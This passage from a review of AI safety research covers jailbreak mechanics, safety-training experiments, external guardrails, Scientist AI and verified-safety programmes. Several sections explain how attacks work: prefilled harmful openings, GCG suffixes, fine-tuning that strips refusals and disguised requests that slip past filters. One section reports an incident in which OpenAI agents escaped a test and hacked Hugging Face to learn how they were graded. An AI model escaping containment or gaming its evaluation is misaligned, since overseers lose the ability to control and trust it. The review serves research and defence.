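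DARPA's speech contests changed the field within a few years because funding depended on the scores. At NeurIPS, the impact statement almost never affected whether a paper was accepted, so authors had little reason to change their research in response. A funder that asked the same questions before paying for a project might have more influence, since the researcher could still choose a different design.

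### Image robustness and interpretability

Two of the largest areas of safety research have had very different results. In the three-conference count, resistance to attacks was the biggest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and much of the early work on it concerned image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. In a standard attack, projected gradient descent, the attacker calculates which way to shift each pixel to increase the classifier's error, makes a small change and repeats. The main defence is to train the classifier on pictures altered by such attacks.

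Despite the many papers, classifiers are still much easier to fool in this way than people are. Ren and colleagues compared 63 image models whose makers had used this defence. Resistance to the attack had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy, so more accurate models tended to be more fragile. Performance on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that happen to confuse classifiers, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, so general progress improved performance on these photographs but not resistance to deliberate attacks.

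Research on robust image classifiers had little effect on products, partly because robust classifiers were often less accurate (an alignment tax) and most companies that sort photographs don't face determined attackers. The research was later useful for language models. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that a chatbot will answer it, uses the same basic idea as projected gradient descent. The image research has probably done more to expose weaknesses in later systems than to remove them from the systems it studied.

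Interpretability overtook attacks as the largest topic in 2023. Ren and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it had no established benchmark. Interpretability has reached a working product, although DARPA's experience suggests that the lack of a benchmark should have held it back. Image robustness had clear scores to improve, but mostly has not reached working products.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) describes a change in research priorities at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had hoped to explain neural networks completely, but this proved very difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. In December 2026, the team shifted towards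 safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

A monitor of this kind could detect a problem that doesn't show in the model's written answers, so it provides something that a more capable model wouldn't provide by itself. But developers add it to a model they have already trained, so it is another form of add-on safety.

It is also hard to say how much the hundreds of interpretability papers contributed. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers in Silva's count use evidence from deployed systems, so most authors can't have known whether their methods would work in a product. Anthropic had its own research team and models, and a year of publicised failures by AI agents had given it a strong commercial reason to watch those models closely. It might well have built these monitors even if university researchers had published very little on the subject.

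## Experiments on safety during pretraining and safety added afterwards

Researchers can train copies of one language model, introducing safety data at a different stage in each, to approximate a controlled test of whether safety works better built in or added afterwards. Several teams have done this with small models since 2023. Safety introduced earlier has usually lasted better when the model was later trained for another purpose. But most of the teams changed more than the timing, and one study found that late safety training can also last.

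### Why late safety training can be shallow

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one based on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each with about 7 billion weights. Both models began more than 96% of their replies with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

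The team then tested the same models without safety training, starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal usually continues, so a model could pass an ordinary safety test even if safety training had changed only how its answers begin.

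To check whether it had done so, the team measured how far safety training had moved the model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The measure, called KL divergence, is

D = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the original model's probability. Suppose for simplicity that the model can only refuse or comply. If training raises the probability of refusing at the first token from 10% to 96%, the divergence there is about 2.05. If it raises the probability of breaking off fifty tokens into a harmful answer from 25% to 30%, the divergence there is less than 0.01. In the real models, too, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

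An attacker can therefore write the first few words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of these words, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Six small training updates on 100 harmful examples also raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers the model produces, so a model that always opens with a refusal almost never has to recover from a harmful start.

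These faults lie in the training examples as much as in the timing, and developers can correct them late in training. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which often made the models harder to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of late training with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the staged version suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method.

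### Human preferences from the start

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran an early comparison on models with only 124 million weights. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, keep personal details private and follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. In the method that worked best overall, the team put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one, so the model could learn from all the text while learning to tell the two kinds apart. The team then prompted the model with the "good" marker. Its average score for offensiveness fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

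For comparison, they trained other models in the ordinary way and added the markers only for the last half or last tenth of training. The model that had markers throughout scored 0.0013 on personal details (lower is better), against 0.0018 and 0.0023 for the models that got them late. The team also had another model write prompts designed to extract personal details. The model with markers throughout leaked more with each round of these attacks, but it took ten rounds to leak as much as a model that got them late did after the first.

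The markers reduced the model's general ability only slightly. It did about as well as an ordinary model on language tests, though it was worse at writing working programs. Deleting the bad text also improved behaviour, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. The team used this distance as a rough measure of lost ability.

The early model also saw more feedback than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of getting more feedback. Korbak and colleagues themselves linked the results to the quantity of feedback. In practice, models that get feedback earlier also tend to get more of it. Even the last tenth of training was a large share by the standards of the time, since projects they cite had used less than 2% of their training for the late stage.

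### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried a more elaborate version on models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite much of the harmful part, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the worst material into moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted warning tags into harmful passages, so that software could later steer the model away from text likely to be tagged.

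All the models then received chat training that included safety examples, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. An ordinary safety test at this point would have shown no benefit from the changes to pretraining. The difference appeared when the team trained the models further on school mathematics problems, much as a customer might adapt a model to a new job.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
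|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Deleting harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen such material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

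The safer models did about as well as the ordinary one on nine tests of general ability. The evidence on excessive caution is less clear. The team found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, but the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from refusing too much.

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the warning tags only during chat training. After training on the mathematics problems, that model answered about 30% of harmful requests. But it had learned from ordinary web text, so it seems to have lacked the rewritten material as well as the early tags. The gap between 30% and 8% therefore probably overstates the effect of adding the tags earlier.

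### What a model knows and what it reads about AI

O'Brien and colleagues tested what information a model could provide, while Maini and colleagues tested whether it would comply with harmful requests. This difference can explain why O'Brien and colleagues got good results by deleting text about biological threats, despite Maini's apparently contradictory finding. A model can't provide information it hasn't learned, but removing virology papers won't train it to refuse a request to help with fraud.

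To decide what to delete, the team had a language model draw up a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents, and a program flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents were kept without further review. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents, and in a stricter version the team deleted all of them. Without any attack, the filtered models did about as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. As in Maini's experiment, filtering had an advantage only when someone trained the models further.

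One of those late safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. Unlike filtering, it helped when an attacker supplied the missing information. Developers who want protection against both kinds of attack therefore have reason to use early and late methods together, though even together the methods failed when an attacker combined both kinds of attack.

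The filtered models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, and never turned any of the models into chatbots. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. This is awkward for safety researchers because models learn from their warnings about dangerous AI, but developers can add examples of well-behaved AI without anyone having to stop writing about the danger.

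In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model.

### The same data at two stages

Pretraining a model again is expensive, so some researchers add safety in a shorter stage between pretraining and chat training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 1 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. For each request, whether harmful or ordinary, the model wrote a short document covering the goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences, then reasoned its way to an answer. A larger model removed poor examples, leaving about 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

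Their most direct test of timing used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model complied with 22.8% of harmful requests when the team used the reasoning examples as ordinary chat training, and with 7.5% when they used the same examples for mid-training. Its average score on tests of ability was also higher with mid-training, at 74.7% compared with 68.9%.

However, both versions started from the same pretrained model, so "earlier" here partly means a different way of training. Mid-training made the model predict every token, including the user's request, as pretraining does. Late training also did better than 22.8% in another test, where the same model complied with 10.8% of harmful requests after chat training on about 10,000 examples of its own reasoning, half of them about safety. Mid-training followed by similar chat training brought this down to 5.5%, so mid-training still helped,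 but by a smaller margin.

The team also tested data from Maini's and Tice's projects. They trained Qwen models on each kind of data, then on chat data that contained no safety examples.

| Safety data used before chat training | Harmful requests answered, 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Rewritten web text, refusals and moral lessons | 37.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
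| Documents about AI behaviour | 28.0% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

When the chat training had no safety examples, only the new method protected the models. The two older kinds of data left them slightly or clearly less safe than no early safety data, which is a serious problem for the idea that safety lasts whenever developers add it early. The older kinds helped when the chat training also included safety examples, cutting the 8B model's rate from 12.6% to about 5%.

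The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, though. Zhao and colleagues added Maini's data to finished models, whereas Maini's models learned from it throughout pretraining. The model with no early safety data also trained on its own reasoning, while the two models trained on older data used examples written by a model trained with the new method.

Safety mid-training didn't reduce general ability. In the test without safety examples, the 8B model with safety mid-training averaged 78.2% on ability tests, compared with 70.7% for the version with no early safety data. A version that had learned from the reasoning of a stronger Anthropic model scored 77.6%, so the gain may come mostly from better examples of reasoning. After a short period of reinforcement learning on 5,000 ordinary requests, the 4B model's safety score fell by only 1.4 points, compared with 13.2 points for the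 same model without mid-training.

### Late safety training that lasted

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, first posted in March 2026, Plaut (2026) expected late safety training to wear off. Plaut tested four models of 7 to 14 billion weights acting as agents with simulated tools. Most of the 144 tasks were legitimate but risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete some files, almost exactly the situation that worried Weld and Etzioni in 1994.

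The companies behind the four models had already given them safety training, but it hadn't prepared them for this work. When a user asked one model to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't give a number, the model guessed the new dose and entered it in the patient's records. Plaut therefore added more safety training, and the same model then asked the user for the dose. In the next stage, Plaut trained the models purely to be helpful.

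To measure how much of the safety survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

For example, on the study's scale from 0 to 3, a model might score 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both. Its persistence would be (2.34 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%, the same as the average Plaut found. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

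This result is compatible with the earlier experiments, which measured a different kind of safety. Qi, Maini and Zhao tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, so training it to answer everything works directly against safety. Plaut's agents mostly had to be careful with reasonable requests. An agent that checks the facts and offers the user clear options typically gets full marks for safety and two out of three for helpfulness, so later training is less likely to remove the habit. Plaut suggests this overlap between safety and helpfulness as an explanation but didn't test it, and couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

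Plaut also didn't train any model for safety early on, so the study is evidence that late training can last, but it doesn't test whether early training adds anything. It did find a substantial alignment tax, meaning that across all the versions, the safer a model became, the less helpful it tended to be, even when Plaut trained for both at once. Some of OpenAI's models scored well on both, so the trade-off can be avoided.

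### Safeguards outside the model

All these experiments test the safety of the model itself. In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the model is often the wrong place to look for safety. A phishing email can read like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the harm is in the page it links to, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They recommend defences where the attacks happen, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links.

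Their argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, though they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should always refuse to make. It also shows a limit of data filtering. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, and a developer can't remove that material from the training data without making the model useless to biologists.

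*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need safeguards outside the model. It objects to Maini's approach because a well-trained model can still face a situation its training didn't cover, and nothing would then stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. A separate controller can stop an arm before it hits someone, but it can't detect that handing over a knife may be dangerous, so the paper proposes one check on the robot's plans and another on its movements.

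Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, also want safeguards on working robots, but they call it a misconception that safety can wait until a capable robot exists. Robot makers mostly collect recordings of successful work, so their training data contains few failures or dangerous situations. Maini's model trained only on safe text had a similar gap in its data.

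Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a flaw in a model's training reaches every copy at once. In a hospital or a bank, several people with different habits may check a decision, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. This is a good reason to have independent checks however well the training went, and a second copy of the same model wouldn't be an independent check.

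How well outside safeguards work depends in turn on what the model is inclined to do. Suppose a check misses 1% of harmful actions. If a model attempts one in every 10,000 tasks, one harmful action gets through per million tasks. If it attempts one in every ten, 1,000 get through. The check will also miss more than 1% if the model looks for weaknesses in it. And when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters, so the only protection left is the model's training. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies more modestly that some measures belong in the model and others around it, and that developers have to judge each case.

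Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after a group of incidents that year. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan write that known control methods would have prevented this, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem.

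They are probably right about that incident, since better isolation would have stopped agents with bad aims as well as careless ones. But the agents worked hard to get round the limits of the test, which supports the other side, because a company that relies on outside controls has to anticipate every such effort.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

None of the controlled comparisons used a model anywhere near the frontier. The largest one pretrained from scratch had 6.9 billion weights. Developers have used early safety data in larger models, but without isolating its effect. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 35-billion-weight model for businesses as safe by design. The team changed its data, pretraining and later training together, so we can't tell from its good test scores which change mattered.

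Early safety training could matter more or less as models get larger. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models retain more of their training data during further training, which would make early choices more important. But companies now put their best models through long reinforcement learning, and the tests so far have been short (Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 requests). Nobody has shown that early safety training would survive a long run like the one Højmark and colleagues studied.

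Most experiments measured whether a model would answer a harmful request. Small models can't carry out long plans or reliably hide what they are doing, so these results are weak evidence about whether early training would prevent deception by a model capable of both. Tice's work comes closest to testing this, because it measured misaligned behaviour and not just refusals.

Cost explains part of the gap, because a fair test of pretraining needs two full runs, one with safety data and one without. Mid-training is much cheaper to test because a company can start two copies from the same pretrained model. OpenAI has begun to look at this, and Zhao and colleagues cite a study that Korbak and others published there in March 2026 on how far the effects of training a model on documents about well-behaved AI extend to new situations.

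## Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI, proposals to build a different kind of system

The experiments on early safety training all used the usual design, a language model that learns from human writing and may later act for its users. Two research programmes would replace that design. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, proposes "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. David Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a system's work comes with a mathematical proof that it will stay within agreed limits. Both programmes have government funding, but so far they have produced mostly arguments rather than working systems.

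### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that two stages of ordinary training give models goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, a concern Russell also raises about imitation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for the effect its answers have on whoever grades them.

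The centre of the Scientist AI design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. Ideally this would be the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from some broad starting assumptions and all the evidence in the training data. The Predictor can only approximate it, because calculating it exactly would take far too much computing.

To keep the Predictor from imitating people, software would first label everything in the training data. It would label measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a particular source said something on a particular date. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026, in *AI Safety*), a company's statement that its product is safe is evidence only that the company said so.

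Suppose the Predictor starts out 70% confident that the product is safe. Companies nearly always praise their products, so it expects this statement 98% of the time if the product is safe and 90% of the time if it isn't. After reading the statement, its confidence should be

(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 72%

The company's statement that its product is safe hardly matters. If the product fails a laboratory test that 5% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones fail, confidence that it is safe should drop to about 14%. A model that had only learned to continue the company's press releases would still describe the product as safe.

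In most fields the data contain many claims and few measurements, so the Predictor has to learn about facts indirectly. A second component, the Explainer, generates possible causes of each statement, always including that the claim is true, and the Predictor gives each cause a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour learning facts over imitating people, because a single fact, such as a compound being toxic, can explain thousands of statements by different people. That seems reasonable for chemistry but less convincing where most sources repeat the same error and nobody has measured anything. The team treats this expectation as an assumption that experiments must test.

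### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can also learn to influence the world if its makers score it on what happens after it answers. For example, a predictor might publish the chance that a bank will collapse. The real chance is 20% if the published figure is low and depositors stay calm, but 95% if the figure is high and they panic. Either forecast, 20% or 95%, is therefore accurate once published. But the 95% forecast gets a better Brier score on average (about 0.05, against 0.16 for the 20% forecast), so a predictor trained on later results would learn to cause the panic.

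Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its answers. They can add later events to the data for a future Predictor, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the bank example, it would find that both figures are consistent. A separate program would then choose between them using a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one.

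Bengio and colleagues also state the condition formally, requiring that swapping equally likely futures make no difference to the training. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and the published predictions affect the odds. A predictor that treats the two directions alike can't drive the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. It could still drive the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. The condition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering, and the team acknowledges that it is hard to test from outside.

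### Checking another system's actions

A Predictor only answers questions, so a separate program, the scaffold, would take a user's goal, make plans and propose actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, the scaffold proposes installing a patch for a software flaw. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software compares these estimates with limits that people have set, and allows the patch, asks for human approval or blocks it.

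The 2026 paper gives an exact rule for blocking an output. The rule converts the probability of harm, *p*, into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and blocks any output that raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold compared with doing nothing. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the rule might treat three patches, with a threshold of 0.5 and a serious outage or break-in as the harm.

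| Action | Predicted chance of harm | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | – | – |
| Install patch A | 3% | None | Allow |
| Install patch B | 6% | 0.19 | Allow |
| Install patch C | 12% | 0.95 | Block |

Doing nothing is also risky here, because attackers could exploit the unpatched flaw. Bengio and colleagues assume that holding back is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. If the system made ten changes that each raised the log-odds as much as patch B, every one would pass, but the chance of harm would rise from 5% to about 27%. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a limit on the total risk, but leave open how to divide it among individual decisions.

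Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero will first use Scientist AI to watch agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and block actions that seem too dangerous. So a design intended to replace today's agents would start out as a safeguard added to them. Lu and Bengio don't expect this safeguard to be enough by itself, and would combine it with strict limits on what an agent can access and with monitoring that the agent can't detect.

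### What the safety theorem proves

The paper, first posted in June 2026, contains a theorem about the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that using the Predictor would raise the log-odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit, even with the blocking rule in place. The theorem has a simple form:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All the networks that training could start from can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the highest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion instead, the limit is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

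The proof takes only a few lines. The result's usefulness depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot and has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If one network in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 mistakes is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

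The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the team offers the figure only as an illustration. But the figure is misleading because a network's mistakes often have a common cause, much as the failures of the safety equipment at Bhopal did. A Predictor that had learned to underrate slowly developing harm might misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for that reason, and the dangerous share could then be closer to one in 100.

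The argument for a small *C* is that no part of the training rewards harm, so training does not select for dangerous networks. This is a good argument against deliberate scheming but a weaker one against shared mistakes, since training could favour a simple rule that misses slow harm just because the rule is easy to learn.

Researchers could test these claims by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding several would refute a low estimate of *R*, but the search couldn't confirm one. Random networks almost never do as well as trained ones, so researchers can't sample the groups that matter most by drawing networks at random.

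The theorem also measures danger by what the ideal posterior would predict, which may differ from what would really happen. If the training data contain no sign of some hazard, a Predictor can count as safe and still let the hazard through. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or interactions between several Predictors. For now, its main use is to show what LawZero's engineers would have to establish.

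### Whether a predictor can stay a predictor

Anyone with a good predictor can build an agent from it. A user could list 1,000 plans for taking over a market, ask how likely each is to succeed and carry out the best one. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't prevent this, but argue that the goal would then be in a program that people can read, limit and stop, instead of hidden among billions of weights. This helps a careful user but doesn't protect against one who removes the blocking rule.

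*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues against using Scientist AI as a guard. It proves that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful model. Roughly, an attacker can disguise a request as a puzzle that the model can solve and the filter can't. A filter as capable as the model might avoid this problem, but the paper argues that there would then be little reason to use the untrusted model.

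LawZero wants to check actions as well as requests, which partly answers this objection. However cleverly someone disguises an order to delete a database, the agent must eventually issue a command that deletes it. Checking a plan can also take less skill than inventing one. But the objection still applies to actions whose effects are hard to foresee, such as installing a long program that a much more capable agent has written. The proof shows that no filter can work in every case, but it concerns specially constructed models, so it doesn't show how often filters would fail in practice.

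The Predictor might also fail to report something it has learned, a problem that alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps because it must state its reasons in sentences, which the Predictor then checks for consistency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a network learns may never appear in words.

### What a guarantee would look like

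Instead of relying on an honest predictor, Dalrymple's approach is to demand proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Bengio and Russell, described designs with three parts:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how actions affect the surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a proof that the system will meet the specification in every situation the world model allows.

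Suppose an AI system has to design a controller for a water tank that holds 100 litres. According to the world model, between 0 and 3 litres flow in each minute, and an open valve lets out 5. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The AI proposes to open the valve for a minute whenever the level is 90 litres or more, and it claims that no minute will ever end with more than 93 litres in the tank. The verifier has two cases to check:

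- If the minute starts below 90 litres, the valve is closed and at most 3 litres flow in, so the level stays below 93.
- If it starts between 90 and 93 litres, the valve is open, so the level ends at 93 + 3 − 5 = 91 at most.

A tank that starts at 50 litres therefore never overflows. The claim about 93 litres is a simple certificate, a piece of evidence that is easier to check than to find. The AI might have had to search for it, but the verifier checked it with only two sums, so nobody has to trust the AI.

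The world model may be wrong, however. If a storm sends in 12 litres in one minute when the tank contains 89, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. Engineers can add a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the inflow exceeds 3 litres a minute, but here it would switch too late. If they had allowed for 12 litres a minute from the start, they would have learned before the storm that the valve is too small for any controller to keep the tank safe if such an inflow lasts.

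The specification may also be incomplete. A controller that always leaves the valve open would satisfy this one, but the tank would soon be empty. Adding a minimum level fixes the problem for a tank, but nobody can list everything that matters for an agent that manages someone's email and money. Researchers had the same difficulty with the robot and the vase.

### ARIA's changes of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, is running the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees, such as in power grids. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified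 its proposals.

One part of the programme would have paid a team to train AI models for this work. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, so companies would probably soon build models with the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this part to the programme's other main strand, which builds the mathematical tools.

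This decision is good evidence that markets determine much of what gets built. A funder that cared about safety concluded that its money would make little difference to the models' abilities, but that companies wouldn't build the tools by themselves, or at least not soon enough. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the tools in training their models, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it harder to fake than a passed test.

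The programme's second change was less encouraging. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan published in May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, explains that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect connections between places such as power stations. The firewall would be useful, but it would use AI to secure ordinary software, whereas the original plan was to control what powerful AI could do.

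By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some for applications, and it was inviting proposals for verifying security-critical systems until 1 July. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann's goals for it are a working toolkit and demonstrations on important systems. The best evidence that such proofs hold up in use comes from an earlier programme at DARPA, the agency behind the speech contests. Its verified software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a helicopter.

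### What AI's success at proofs changes

Formal verification has always been slow, and the effort required has grown quickly with the size of the program. AI is removing this obstacle. During 2026, AI systems proved major mathematical results in forms that computers could check, and the same ability can help prove that a program meets its specification. This is a large gain for software, because programmers can often write down exactly what a component should do.

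It helps much less with systems that act among people. A mathematician's conjecture is already an exact statement, so the only difficulty is proving it. In the water-tank example, an AI could find the certificate instantly, but it would need rainfall records to know whether 3 litres a minute was a reasonable maximum, and it would have to ask the owner whether an empty tank was acceptable. To prove that a new drug is harmless, researchers would need a mathematical model of the human body that nobody has.

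Ammann similarly argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so these need the most careful checking. ARIA is funding work on ways for people to write specifications with AI and look for cases they have missed. This work could become more urgent as proofs get easier to produce, because an AI that is very good at satisfying specifications will also be good at finding solutions like the open valve. Better proof search solves a real problem for software, but for general-purpose agents, writing the right specification is harder than proving that a system meets it.

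### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun, who designed the early neural network LeNet, has proposed another alternative to language models, which he calls objective-driven AI. The system has a learned world model that predicts the results of possible actions. Before acting, it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total penalty. Part of the penalty measures how far the system is from completing its task, and other parts, the guardrail objectives, increase it for dangerous behaviour. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail that adds a huge penalty for moving quickly near a person while holding a knife.

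The guardrails are part of every decision, much as Weld and Etzioni's constraints were part of every plan. But they work only if the robot correctly predicts that its arm will come near a person and its designers have thought of the danger. An effective search would also tend to find any action whose harm the system underestimates. Russell's objection to machines with fixed objectives therefore applies here too.

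In 2025, researchers at Meta used V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video, to plan the movements of a robot arm. The result supports the idea of planning with a learned world model, but the researchers didn't test whether guardrail objectives keep a capable system safe. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company to develop world models.

### Money, scale and the market

LawZero has much more money than most safety projects. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it had US$30 million when it began and over US$35 million two months later. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will spend the new money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing facilities in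 Canada.

LawZero's funding is similar to what a company can spend on developing a single leading model, but it also has to pay for salaries and failed experiments. LawZero's design can't borrow much from existing models. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from a pretrained language model, which may already have picked up human drives, although they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence. Their paper sets out requirements for a Predictor but doesn't describe a trained one, and they haven't yet written the full procedure for labelling the data. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

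Even if the Predictor works, customers might prefer agents that simply do what they ask. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle be as capable as a language model trained with the same data and computing, since labelling who said something removes no information, but they haven't tested this. A guard for other companies' agents seems easier to sell, because customers could keep the agents they already use, and a business that has lost a database to an agent has an obvious reason to want a guard. But if the guard must be about as capable as the agent, checking every step could roughly double the computing bill. To avoid that, LawZero would have to make the checks much cheaper or limit them to the riskiest actions.

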